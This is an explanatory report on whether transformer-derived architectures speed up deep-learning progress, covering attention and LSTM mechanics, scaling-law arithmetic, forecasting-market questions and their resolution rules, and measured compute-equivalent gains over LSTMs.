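# Forecasting whether transformer-based architectures speed up progress in deep learning

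## What a transformer is and what the forecast is about

The transformer is a design for artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task by adjusting many numbers, called parameters, until their outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning is the branch of AI that builds such networks with many layers. Google researchers introduced the transformer in the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" as a way to translate text. Nearly all leading language models now use it or a design based on it.

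Whether the design makes deep learning as a whole advance faster is a separate, harder question. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where volunteers give probabilities for future events, have tried to estimate the probability in *Will transformer derived architectures accelerate progress in deep learning?* In October 2024, the median forecast was 31.5%. Interpreting this figure requires knowing what a transformer does differently from earlier networks and what "accelerate" would look like in a series of measurements.

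### From recurrent networks to self-attention

Before 2017 the usual design for text was the recurrent network, most often a variant called the LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM takes in a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and carries forward a memory, which is a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. At step t the network combines the new token with its own previous output hₜ₋₁. From these it computes a proposed addition to the memory, gₜ, and three "gates", which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of each old memory entry survives, the input gate iₜ sets how much of the proposal goes in, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the result passes on:

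cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the memory, the multiplication is entry by entry, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. In the sentence "The owl that had slept through the storm cleaned itself", the network updates its memory seven times between "owl" and "itself", so when it reaches "itself" it has only the information about the owl that those updates preserved.

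The same chain limits the speed of training. Each step needs the output of the one before it, so a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in sequence. The chips that train neural networks get their speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, and the chain leaves much of that capacity idle. Engineers can reduce the problem by running many texts side by side, or by computing in advance the part of each step that depends only on the new token, but neither method shortens the chain within a single text.

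Self-attention removes the chain. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It gets them by multiplying the token's current representation by three tables of parameters that it has learned in training. Stack the queries of all tokens as the rows of a table Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and the operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each query and key. The product QKᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, namely the query of the first multiplied entry by entry with the key of the second and summed. Scores of this kind tend to grow as the lists get longer, and dividing by √d cancels that growth. (Without it, nearly all the weight would often land on a single token, and training would have little left to adjust.) Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score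 and dividing by the row's total.

For example, suppose the text is "owl cleaned itself" and d = 4. Let the query for "itself" be (2, 1, 0, 0) and the keys be (2, 0, 0, 1) for "owl", (0, 2, 1, 0) for "cleaned" and (0, 0, 2, 1) for "itself". The scores are then 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns those into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were single numbers, say 10, 0 and 2, the new representation of "itself" would be 0.67 × 10 + 0.24 × 0 + 0.09 × 2, or about 6.8. Most of that comes from "owl" in one step, and it would still take only one step if a thousand words separated "owl" from "itself".

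The row for "itself" does not depend on the rows for the other two words, so a chip can compute all three together. In training, a language model has to predict each token from the ones before it, so its designers block each token's access to later ones. The computation still runs in parallel because the whole text is known in advance. This advantage is mostly limited to training. When a transformer writes new text, it produces one token at a time, as an LSTM does, because each new token depends on the last. A complete transformer runs several attention operations side by side, follows them with a small network that processes each token separately, and stacks dozens of such layers. It also needs information about word order, which the formula does not include.

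Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the input length. Three tokens make 9 scores, 1,000 make a million, and 2,000 make four million. Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, a history from March 2022, describes how this shaped a transformer built to classify images. Attention between all pixels would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers cut each picture into squares, by default 16 pixels on a side, and treated each square as a token. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that reduces the number of pairs from about 2.5 billion to about 38,000. Reducing computation is also a main motive for hybrid architectures, which keep some self-attention layers and replace others with layers that need less of it. These hybrids make it less obvious which architectures count as "transformer-derived".

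### Loss, compute and scaling laws

To compare designs, researchers need a measure of performance and a measure of resources. For language models, the measure of performance is usually the training loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising that probability to one in two would lower the loss to about 0.69.

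The measure of resources is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. For a transformer with N parameters trained on D tokens, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula leaves out the pairwise scores of attention, which matters little for short inputs but makes it increasingly inaccurate for very long ones. In models that send each token through only a portion of the network, N counts only the parameters in that portion.

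Within a family of similar models, loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers describe it by a scaling law, a power law of the form

L = aC^(−α)

On a chart with logarithmic axes, this relationship is a straight line sloping down, where *a* sets the line's height and α sets its steepness. Many versions add a constant because no model can predict text perfectly. The exponent α is small. If it is 0.05, for illustration, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

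Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute. Suppose a new architecture lowers a by 10% and leaves α unchanged. To get the same improvement, the old architecture would need (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, times as much training compute. This factor is the innovation's compute-equivalent gain, and here it is the same for small and large models.

If an architecture instead raises the exponent α, its advantage keeps growing as training budgets grow. For example, if α rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the lines for the old and new designs cross at some budget where both do equally well. Below that budget, the new design is worse. At 100 times that budget, it does as well as the old design would with 2.5 times the compute, and at 10,000 times, it does as well as the old design would with 6.3 times the compute. If budgets rose tenfold a year, this advantage would grow by a factor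 of about 1.6 every year. There is some sign of this pattern in early work on images, where Quanta Magazine reports that transformers needed more training compute before they beat conventional networks.

### A one-off gain and an acceleration

Architecture is one contributor to algorithmic progress. *Direct approach interactive model*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, defines algorithmic progress as improvement in algorithms and architectures that lowers the compute needed for a given level of performance. Researchers can track this progress by fixing a level of loss and recording how much compute the best available method needs to reach it each year.

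The table does this with invented numbers. In the first column, the required compute halves every year. The other columns add a new architecture in year 2.

| Year | No new architecture | One-off gain | One-off gain, adopted over two years | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 512 | 512 | 512 | 512 |
| 2 | 256 | 64 | 128 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
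| 4 | 64 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

With the one-off gain, the new architecture cuts the requirement by an extra factor of four, and then the requirement halves each year as before. The field stays permanently ahead of where it would have been but moves no faster. With the acceleration, the requirement falls to a quarter of the previous year's level each year from year 2 on, so the lead over the first column grows from 2 times in year 2 to 16 times in year 5.

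In year 3, all three columns with a new architecture stand at 32, so they can't be told apart by that year's level alone. The annual rates help, but not always. A one-off gain that takes two years to spread produces exactly the same series as an acceleration through year 3, and the two differ only in years 4 and 5.

Transformers were adopted slowly in this way, at least across fields. According to Quanta Magazine, language processing lagged behind computer vision until transformers arrived and quickly took the lead in text. The Vision Transformer, which cuts pictures into squares, was presented at a conference in May 2021 and classified images with over 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test set. At the start of 2022, an updated version ranked second on ImageNet, behind a design that combined attention with convolution (the older method, which builds up an image from small local patches),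 while purely convolutional networks barely made the top ten. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, also has transformer components. If each field gets a one-off gain in a different year, the average across fields can show several years of unusually fast progress even though no field has sped up permanently.

"Accelerate" may mean either the jump or the lasting change in rate. Evidence for the jump is much easier to find, but the rest of this report uses the word to mean the lasting change.

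### The Metaculus question

The question is number 5173 on Metaculus. It probably opened in the second half of 2020, because a companion question about language modelling, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), has a lower number and opened on 27 July 2020, though this evidence is only suggestive.

Its known probabilities all come from the autumn of 2024, and they barely move. On 8 October, 71 people had made a forecast, with a median of 31.5% and a mean of 28.3%. A mean below the median suggests that some of them had gone very low. Metaculus listed it at 32% on 20 October and, on 23 November, at 30%, among the questions similar to Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*

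These forecasts do not imply doubt about the transformer itself. In the list of 20 October, the community also gave a 72% chance that transformer models would be the state of the art on most language-processing benchmarks at the start of 2027. Barnett's question about deep learning and AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability) stood at 95% with 267 forecasters. The groups of forecasters differ, so the comparison is loose, but one can consistently expect transformers to remain the state of the art and deep learning to reach AGI, and still think that the pace of progress will not change.

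It is unclear exactly what the 71 forecasters were predicting. The copy of 8 October shows no resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question ends as yes or no. It also shows no closing date or outcome, and none of these can be found elsewhere. It is therefore unknown whether the question has resolved, and the 31.5% is best treated as a probability for the question as worded in its title.

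### Two readings

Some indirect evidence of how people understood it comes from *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a June 2022 essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could improve its own design and that the improved version could then improve it further. Soares argued that the idea mattered less as a prediction of how the first powerful AI would arise than as a reason to think that a smart enough AI would rapidly outgrow human abilities.

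Participants in the discussion under the essay disagreed about how much AI systems would contribute to AI research. One expected something like ordinary research and development, with innovations that would cut the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of two or perhaps ten. A second thought a factor of a hundred was more natural, reasoning that an AI that understood neural networks well enough to do leading research would understand neuroscience, chips and compilers about as well, and could combine them in ways that human specialists do not. To get both sides on record, the second participant pointed to several Metaculus questions, including the one on transformers and one on when AI systems would be able to develop AI software. The complaint about those two questions was that they lumped radical AI-driven research together with the mundane kind.

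That complaint makes sense only if the transformer question is about AI-driven research, and the participant who replied read it the same way. The first participant found the question oddly phrased, partly because work with LSTMs might already have satisfied it. They expected transformers to do better than recurrent networks in such applications, but not to change the overall rate of progress much by 2025. The participant who replied also guessed that the standard was clear, so the page very likely displayed some written rules in 2022. These are only two people, and the other forecasters may have understood the title differently.

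The title could also simply mean that deep learning advances faster because transformers are better models for the same resources. The scaling-law arithmetic above describes this direct effect. The 2022 discussion instead takes the title to mean the research effect, in which transformer models speed up deep learning by doing part of the research, such as writing code, proposing architectures or running experiments.

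A model that helps with research can produce an acceleration more easily than a better architecture can. A better architecture gives a one-off gain unless it steepens the scaling law or opens the way to a stream of further improvements. A model that helps with research improves the process that produces such gains. If AI assistance doubled the speed of research once and never improved again, algorithmic progress would in principle run at twice its old rate from then on, as the last column of the table shows. In practice, the speedup may well be smaller, since experiments also need compute and the remaining ideas may be harder to find.

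AI assistance might keep improving, and the gains could then compound. In a simple model, each improvement makes k new ones possible, so improvements multiply if k is above 1. A commenter under Soares' essay objected that even weak systems can have k above 1, and that the interesting quantity is how long each round takes. For example, if k is 1.1 and each round takes a year, a round ten years later brings about 2.6 times as many improvements as the first. If each round takes a month, a round ten years later brings more than 90,000 times as many.

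The participants also disagreed about how much warning there would be. The one who expected ordinary research and development thought AI would speed up architecture design slightly before it did so radically. In that case, yearly measurements should detect the effect while it is still small. The other pointed out that specific abilities can appear abruptly in language models even while their loss improves smoothly, so the first model able to merge ideas from two distant papers might produce five useful ideas as easily as one. If so, seeing no speedup so far is weaker evidence about next year.

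How a forecaster interprets the question can matter more than any of this. Someone might think it 20% likely that better architectures have caused a lasting increase in the rate of progress, and 60% likely that transformer models will do so by helping with research. If that person sees only the title and is 70% sure it means the direct effect, they should answer 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%, which is 32%. A second person who thought each effect 32% likely would give the same answer, despite disagreeing with the first about the probability of both effects.

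## Wording the question so that it can be settled

The title of the Metaculus question leaves five things open: which models count as transformer-derived, how to measure progress, how large and lasting a rise in its rate must be, what alternative history to compare it with, and who decides the answer. Forecasters have written many related questions, some with detailed rules. Most of these are about whether transformers will keep their lead, and most are on Manifold, a website where users trade on future events with play money. A share pays one unit if the answer is Yes, so a price of 0.68 corresponds to a probability of 68%.

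### What counts as transformer-derived

Mixture-of-experts models are the easiest case. In each layer of a standard transformer, one small network processes every token after attention. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, called experts, and saves computation by sending each token to only a few of them. Attention works as before, so question writers generally count these models as transformers, but a poorly worded rule can exclude them by accident. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* is a market on a bet between two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush. A trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models reported his answer as, roughly, that they are transformers as long as their experts are. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* has a similar rule. Experts usually contain no attention, so either rule, read literally, could exclude nearly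 every mixture-of-experts model.

Text diffusion models are harder to classify. They start from blanks or noise and fill in the text over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. The procedure is new, but the network that makes each pass is usually a transformer. Under the rules of Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, a model can write in parallel like this and still be "transformer-like". Text diffusion counts as a new architecture in two other Manifold questions, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* and *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs*, the second of which uses a question by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. For a forecast about architecture, it makes more sense to classify a model by its network than by the order in which it writes.

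Linear attention and state-space models cause the most trouble, because they are nearly the same thing. In ordinary attention, the weight of an earlier token depends on e raised to its score, so the network has to compare each new query with every earlier key. Linear attention replaces that weight with a plain product, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is a simple function that keeps the numbers positive. The network can then add up the keys and values of all earlier tokens once and apply each new query to the total. Leaving out a scaling step, the calculation is

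Sₜ = aₜSₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ

outputₜ = φ(qₜ)ᵀSₜ

with aₜ = 1. Here S is a table of fixed size that the network updates token by token, much as an LSTM updates its memory. A state-space model is a recurrent design whose memory follows a simple linear rule, which lets a chip process a whole text in parallel during training. If aₜ is below 1, so that old entries fade, the equation is essentially that of Mamba-2, a well-known state-space model.

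Under the first-AGI market's rules, linear attention counts as attention, but state-space operations do not. For a hybrid to qualify as a transformer, attention must also do more than half of the mixing between tokens, measured by parameter count. A hybrid might have two layers of ordinary attention and six layers of the same size that use the equation above. If its developers call those six layers linear attention, the model qualifies because attention does all the mixing. It does not qualify if they call them state-space layers, since attention then does only a quarter.

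Other writers used different criteria. Under Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, a hybrid with transformer components never counts against transformers, however few attention layers it has. For Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means "state of the art"), the AI researcher Leo Gao counts a model as something new only if it differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. He gave no list of components to check. Traders asked in the comments about Mamba and other designs, which Gao's rule doesn't clearly settle.

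| Market | Mixture-of-experts | Linear attention | Hybrid with few attention layers | Pure state-space model | Text diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, first AGI | transformer | transformer | not a transformer | not a transformer | depends on the network inside |
| Manifold, best multimodal model | not mentioned | transformer | transformer | not a transformer | transformer |
| Manifold, loss of dominance | not mentioned | listed as an alternative | transformer | listed as an alternative | not mentioned |
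| Manifold, architectural advance | not new | not mentioned | new if the fusion is significant | new | new |

A more stable test is to check what each layer stores. A self-attention layer keeps a separate key and value for every earlier token in its range and compares each new query with every one of those keys. A linear-attention or state-space layer keeps only a summary of fixed size. Anyone with the model's code can check this, whatever the developers call the layer. A workable rule is to count a model as transformer-derived if at least half of the layers that move information between tokens are self-attention layers, and as attention-free if none are. Hybrids with fewer than half need a separate rule, which can depend on the question. An experiment that compares two designs can leave them out, but a question about which design leads the field has to assign them to one of the two categories.

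### What to measure, and how large a rise to require

Most existing questions are about which design holds the state of the art and give few details about the tests. The Frankle–Rush bet refers to most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing without listing them. The criteria for the loss-of-dominance market include a few example benchmarks, along with deployed products, published research and adoption by major labs, but there is no rule for when these conflict.

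Naming a single test creates a different risk, that researchers will stop using it. In 2020, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best perplexity that any model would reach on WikiText-103, a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is an exact measure, equal to e raised to the loss, but developers of leading models now seldom report it for this collection. Metaculus closed the question to new forecasts in February 2025, with 103 forecasters, and scheduled the resolution for December 2026.

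Measures other than benchmarks can be worse. An analysis from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, criticised two such measures that forecasters had used as signs of AI progress. The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers that mostly run numerical simulations, and some of these machines lack the graphics chips that AI training relies on. The number of new preprints over six months may depend more on the timing of conferences than on underlying growth.

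The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is a better choice, because it separates better methods from bigger budgets. But any fixed level goes out of date, since few researchers train a new model just to reach an old score with less compute. Statisticians solve the same problem in price indices by chaining. Here, one can measure the fall in compute from 2026 to 2027 at one level of performance and the fall from 2027 to 2028 at a higher one, then multiply the two factors.

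The size of the rise needs a definition too. If the required compute falls threefold a year, "50% faster" could mean a 4.5-fold fall (3 × 1.5) or a 5.2-fold fall (3 to the power of 1.5). The second is the natural choice because yearly factors multiply. Counting halvings gives the same result, with 1.58 halvings a year becoming 2.38.

The window has to continue after a one-off gain has finished spreading. In the earlier table of invented numbers, when a one-off gain takes two years to spread, the pace averages 1.5 halvings a year over years 2 to 5, compared with a normal pace of one. That average would pass a test for a 50% rise, even though the pace has returned to normal by the end of the window. The one-off gain would fail the test if the last two years also had to pass on their own.

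### Which alternative history to compare with

In the 2022 discussion under Soares' essay, one participant objected that earlier work with LSTMs might already have met the question's conditions. The best-known work of this kind is neural architecture search, which uses one neural network to design others. In a version that Google researchers published in 2016, a recurrent network describes a new network piece by piece. The researchers train the new network, measure its accuracy, and use the result to adjust the recurrent network so that it proposes more designs like the successful ones.

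If work of this kind is enough for a Yes, we learn nothing about transformers from the answer. Otherwise, the answer depends on how much better than LSTMs transformers have to be, and the title gives no figure. The participant forecast no large effect on the overall rate of progress by 2025, but didn't define "large" or say how to measure the overall rate, so two people could look at the same data from 2025 and disagree about whether the forecast came true.

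I think the objection is correct as a criticism of the title.

A control group separates the effect of transformers from that of other tools. One group of researchers gets transformer models, and the other gets every other tool, including architecture search with LSTMs. Only the extra speed of the first group counts.

A question about the direct effect of transformers should name a known older design to compare them with, such as the LSTMs of 2017, because an experiment can make that comparison. One could instead compare transformers with the LSTMs that another decade of work would have produced, or with whatever else researchers would have invented. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so a question that depends on it will probably end in an argument. The choice of comparison can change the answer. Suppose that transformers cut the required compute by a factor of four in 2017,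 and that without them someone would have found an equally good design in 2020. The gain is permanent relative to the LSTMs of 2017, but lasts only three years relative to what would have happened without transformers.

### Who decides, and when

Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated that fewer than 5% of markets on the betting site Polymarket end contentiously, and thought the share was much higher for AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus. One likely reason is that leading developers often keep their architectures secret. The creator of the multimodal market promised to wait until information about the architecture comes out, which may never happen. The first-AGI market falls back on how the developers describe their model, which guarantees an answer but could let a marketing department determine it. For a question about trends, it is better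 to use the best model with a published design.

Manifold also normally lets a market's creator decide how it resolves. Gao reserved the right to use his own judgement if evaluations conflict, and the multimodal market depends entirely on its creator's view of which model is most capable. The creator of the Frankle–Rush market appears to have deleted their account, and one trader complained that the bet's web page gives no details.

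The question also needs a rule for close calls. Gao's market resolves Yes if the result is too close to call, because no other architecture has then clearly surpassed transformers. By the same reasoning, a question about acceleration should resolve No if the evidence is too close to call, because the evidence would not have shown that the pace changed.

Rules for fallback sources need similar care. Manifold's *When will a non-Transformer model become the top open source LLM?* depends on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The question switches to another ranking if Hugging Face disappears or becomes obscure, but it does not clearly cover the case where the company does well and closes the leaderboard.

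### Why similar questions got different odds

In May 2024, Aldred and elifland put the question *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* to Metaculus forecasters. It asks whether transformers will lead on most tests of language processing, so it is almost identical to the Frankle–Rush bet. Both concern 1 January 2027. The table compares them with Gao's market and the older Metaculus question about language modelling.

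| Question | Earlier probability | Later probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: transformers lead language modelling in December 2025 | 85% (October 2024) | 94% (November 2025) |
| Aldred and elifland: transformers lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | 72% (October 2024) | 98% (late 2025) |
| Manifold: transformers lead language modelling at the start of 2026 | 68% (December 2024) | 97% (December 2025) |
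| Manifold: the Frankle–Rush bet, 1 January 2027 | 56% (August 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

Some of these increases come from the deadline getting closer. Suppose the chance of transformers losing their lead is the same every month. If they keep it, the price of Gao's Manifold market should rise from 68% in December 2024 to about 98% in mid-December 2025. The actual price was 97%, so traders need not have changed their minds about transformers. By the same calculation, the older Metaculus question should have reached about 99% with a month to go. It rose more slowly, to 87% in January 2025 and 94% in November. Some forecasters may not have updated old forecasts, or may have doubted how Metaculus would resolve the question.

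The passage of time alone would have raised the forecast on Aldred and elifland's question from 72% to about 85% by November 2025, but it had already reached 90% on Metaculus by about February and stood at 98% late in the year. Either forecasters became more confident or more confident people joined. There were 13 forecasters at the start and 19 at the end, so a few newcomers could have moved the median a long way.

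The largest gap is between the forecasts for this question and the Frankle–Rush bet. In about August 2025, this question stood at 92% on Metaculus and the bet at 56%, so the gap can't be due to forecasts being made at different times. The wording makes the gap harder to explain, because the bet refers to a "Transformer-like" model, which should be an easier condition to meet than a transformer.

Hybrids may explain the difference between 98% and 64%. A trader asked whether models such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, would count, and the proposition's wording leaves this unclear. But for hybrids to explain the whole difference, there would have to be a 34% chance that the leading model is one that most people would call a transformer and the judge would not. Other markets give mixed evidence. In April 2026, the loss-of-dominance market, where hybrids count in favour of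 transformers, implied an 85% chance that transformers would stay dominant through 2027. Hybrids also count in the multimodal market, which stood at only 63%. These two markets had 6 and 10 traders, so neither price is strong evidence.

Play money is probably part of the explanation too. A share bought for 0.64 in April 2026 would pay 1 in January 2027, a return of 56%. If the money were real, a few people who believed the 98% would have pushed the price up quickly, but they have less reason to look at a play-money market. The price did rise after August 2025, and one trader gave up a No position, believing that research was moving from new architectures to better reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

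Market prices can seem contradictory when the questions behind them differ. Traders in the open-model market gave a 60% chance that a non-transformer would top the leaderboard by the end of 2026, while those in the Carlini market gave an 80% chance that the best AI system at the start of 2027 would still be a slightly modified transformer. The first question covers only open models and resolves Yes if a non-transformer ranks first for even a single day. The second covers all models on one fixed date.

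The older Metaculus question was due to resolve in December 2025, and Gao's market in January 2026. Their final rulings are unclear, though the last prices leave little doubt about what forecasters expected. The other two remain open until January 2027.

### Keeping the lead and speeding up progress

None of these prices measures the probability that transformers will accelerate progress. In October 2024, a single Metaculus page showed an 85% probability that transformers would keep their lead in language modelling and a 32% probability that they would accelerate progress. Anyone who accepted both figures would have to assign a probability of at least 53% (85 − 32) to transformers keeping their lead without accelerating progress.

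A design can keep its lead for reasons that have little to do with its merits. One trader in Gao's market bet on Yes because large training runs are expensive and labs would be reluctant to risk one on a new architecture. If that is right, transformers could stay dominant even if a better design exists, because no one has paid to test it at full scale. Their dominance would then be slowing progress. Gao's rule for close calls also resolves the market to Yes when transformers have no advantage.

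Transformers could also speed up progress yet lose their lead, if transformer models helped researchers find a better architecture. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, betting that researchers will find one that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs.

### Three questions that could be settled

For all three drafts below, the question writer names three judges in advance, none of whom has a stake in the outcome. The judges decide by majority within 90 days of the last date in the question and publish their reasons. If the evidence is too close to call, they answer No. They exclude any model whose architecture matters to the answer but is not public.

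The first draft of the question covers the direct effect. A better architecture produces a lasting acceleration mainly if its advantage grows with the training budget, so this draft is worded to test for that growth.

Does the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grow with training compute? The answer is Yes if experiments published from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2029 show that the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at least doubles when training compute rises a hundredfold. This gain is the LSTM's training compute divided by the compute a transformer needs to reach the same loss on new text. An eligible experiment trains both designs from scratch on the same text, allows both the same number of tuning runs, and covers LSTM budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The transformers must use self-attention in every layer, and hybrids are excluded. The judges calculate the gain from the published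 training results and take the median if several experiments are eligible. If none is eligible, the judges accept experiments that meet the other conditions but cover only a tenfold range of budgets, and require the gain to grow by a factor of at least 1.4. If there are none of these either, they void the question.

With the exponents from the earlier example, 0.05 for the old design and 0.06 for the new, the gain would grow by a factor of about 2.2, so the answer would be Yes. If the gain stayed at a factor of ten for every budget, the answer would be No, because the improvement would be one-off. A Yes implies faster progress only while training budgets keep growing.

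The second draft covers the research effect and deals with the LSTM objection through its control group.

Do transformer models make deep-learning research at least 50% faster? The answer is Yes if randomised trials that run between 1 January 2028 and 31 December 2029, with results public by 30 June 2030, find that researchers without transformer models take at least 1.5 times as long to reach the same results. An eligible trial has at least 40 experienced deep-learning researchers and projects that normally take two weeks or more, including the time to run experiments. The organisers set a target for each project in advance and randomly decide whether the researchers may use transformer models on it. If not, the researchers may use any other software, including architecture search with LSTMs. Both groups get the same compute for experiments. Any model with self-attention layers, including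 a hybrid, counts as a transformer model. The judges use the published results to calculate the ratio of median completion times in each trial, then take the median ratio across trials. If no trial is eligible, they use the largest survey from the same period that asks at least 200 deep-learning researchers how much transformer models speed up their work. The median answer must then be at least a factor of two, because self-reports are less reliable. If there is no such survey, the judges void the question.

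The whole field may not move 50% faster even if the answer is Yes, because the projects in a trial may not be the ones that limit progress, and total compute for experiments may not keep up with faster researchers. The third draft therefore measures the overall pace directly, without any condition about architecture.

> Is algorithmic progress at least 50% faster than it was before the transformer? The answer is Yes if the training compute needed for a given performance falls at least 1.5 times as fast, in halvings per year, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 as it did from 2012 to 2017. This must hold for both language modelling and image classification, and also for 2029 and 2030 taken alone. The judges use Epoch AI's public data on training compute and benchmark results as of 30 June 2031. They chain the yearly changes so that the level of performance can rise over time. If a year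 has fewer than five usable models in one of the fields, they combine that year with the next. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing these data, the judges choose another public dataset before they calculate any rates. If the data cover only one of the two fields, the judges use that field alone. If the data cover neither, the judges void the question.

The years from 2017 to 2026 fall outside both windows, so a one-off gain from adopting transformers in that period cannot make the answer Yes. The draft also does not specify a cause. If the answer here were Yes and the answers to the other two were No, the more likely causes would be larger research budgets, more researchers or better training data.

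## Measuring how much training compute the transformer saves

One measure of the transformer's direct effect is its compute-equivalent gain, which is the training compute an older network needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the transformer needs. Published estimates include 7, 61 and 352. They differ partly because the gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. If the gain keeps growing as training runs get larger, a better architecture could lead to a lasting acceleration in progress.

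### A ratio from two training runs

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, worked out the ratio for machine translation. Their older model was Seq2Seq, an LSTM system from 2014 that took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The smaller transformer in the 2017 paper took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, and its developers told them that it had matched Seq2Seq at English-to-French translation about 20% of the way through its run. The gain is therefore

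4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

These two models are also three years apart, so the comparison attributes all the other improvements from that period to the transformer. Hernandez and Brown made a second comparison with GNMT, Google's recurrent translation system from the year before the transformer. Training GNMT took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the larger transformer matched its performance 68% of the way through a training run of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is only a ninefold saving. GNMT already combined LSTMs with an early form of attention, so ninefold is roughly the saving from dropping recurrence and keeping attention.

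Both ratios include all of the older model's training run but only part of the transformer's. If the older model had nearly reached its final score well before the end, the ratio is too high. Hernandez and Brown found this problem in their own main result, a 44-fold saving in image classification between 2012 and 2019. The 2012 model, AlexNet, reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and counting only those 62 would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. If Seq2Seq nearly reached its final score the same fraction of the way through its run, its ratio would fall from 61 to 42.

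Counting operations also leaves out how fully each design uses its chips. An LSTM works through its steps one after another, which keeps much of a chip idle, so the transformer probably cut training time and expense by more than these ratios. Savings in operations and in money can differ widely. In one image-classification task, Hernandez and Brown measured a tenfold saving in operations, while entrants to a public contest had cut the dollar cost 184-fold through a mix of better methods, faster chips, lower prices and fuller use of the hardware.

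### When the gain grows with the budget

A single ratio applies to one level of performance. To find out how the gain changes with the budget, researchers need a loss curve for each design. Let L be the part of the loss above the minimum that any model could reach, and suppose the LSTM follows L = a_L·C^(−α_L) and the transformer L = a_T·C^(−α_T). If a transformer trained with compute C reaches some loss, the LSTM needs a larger amount, C_L, to reach it too:

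a_L·C_L^(−α_L) = a_T·C^(−α_T)

Solving for C_L gives

C_L = (a_L/a_T)^(1/α_L) · C^(α_T/α_L)

and dividing by C gives the gain:

G(C) = (a_L/a_T)^(1/α_L) · C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every budget. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) gets the same result for two newer designs, assuming they share an exponent. If the transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with C. In the extreme case where it is twice as large, the older design's compute has to grow with the square of the newer one's (*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, 2026).

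Suppose, for illustration, that training budgets grow fivefold every year and the ratio of exponents is 1.3. The gain then grows by a factor of 5^0.3, or about 1.6, every year. A tenfold gain today would become about 110-fold in five years, even if nobody improved the transformer further.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated these curves by training LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, in sequences of 128 tokens. For each design, they took the lowest loss any run reached at each level of compute, subtracted 1.9 as an estimate of the unavoidable loss, and fitted a power law from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The figures here come from the paper's later revision unless noted.

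| Design | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer, 2017 style | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer, modern | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The 2017-style transformer is the modern one with four later changes reversed, in the activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Reversing them barely changes the exponent, so nearly all of the difference in steepness comes from switching from the LSTM to the transformer. The modern transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4, where both losses include the unavoidable part.

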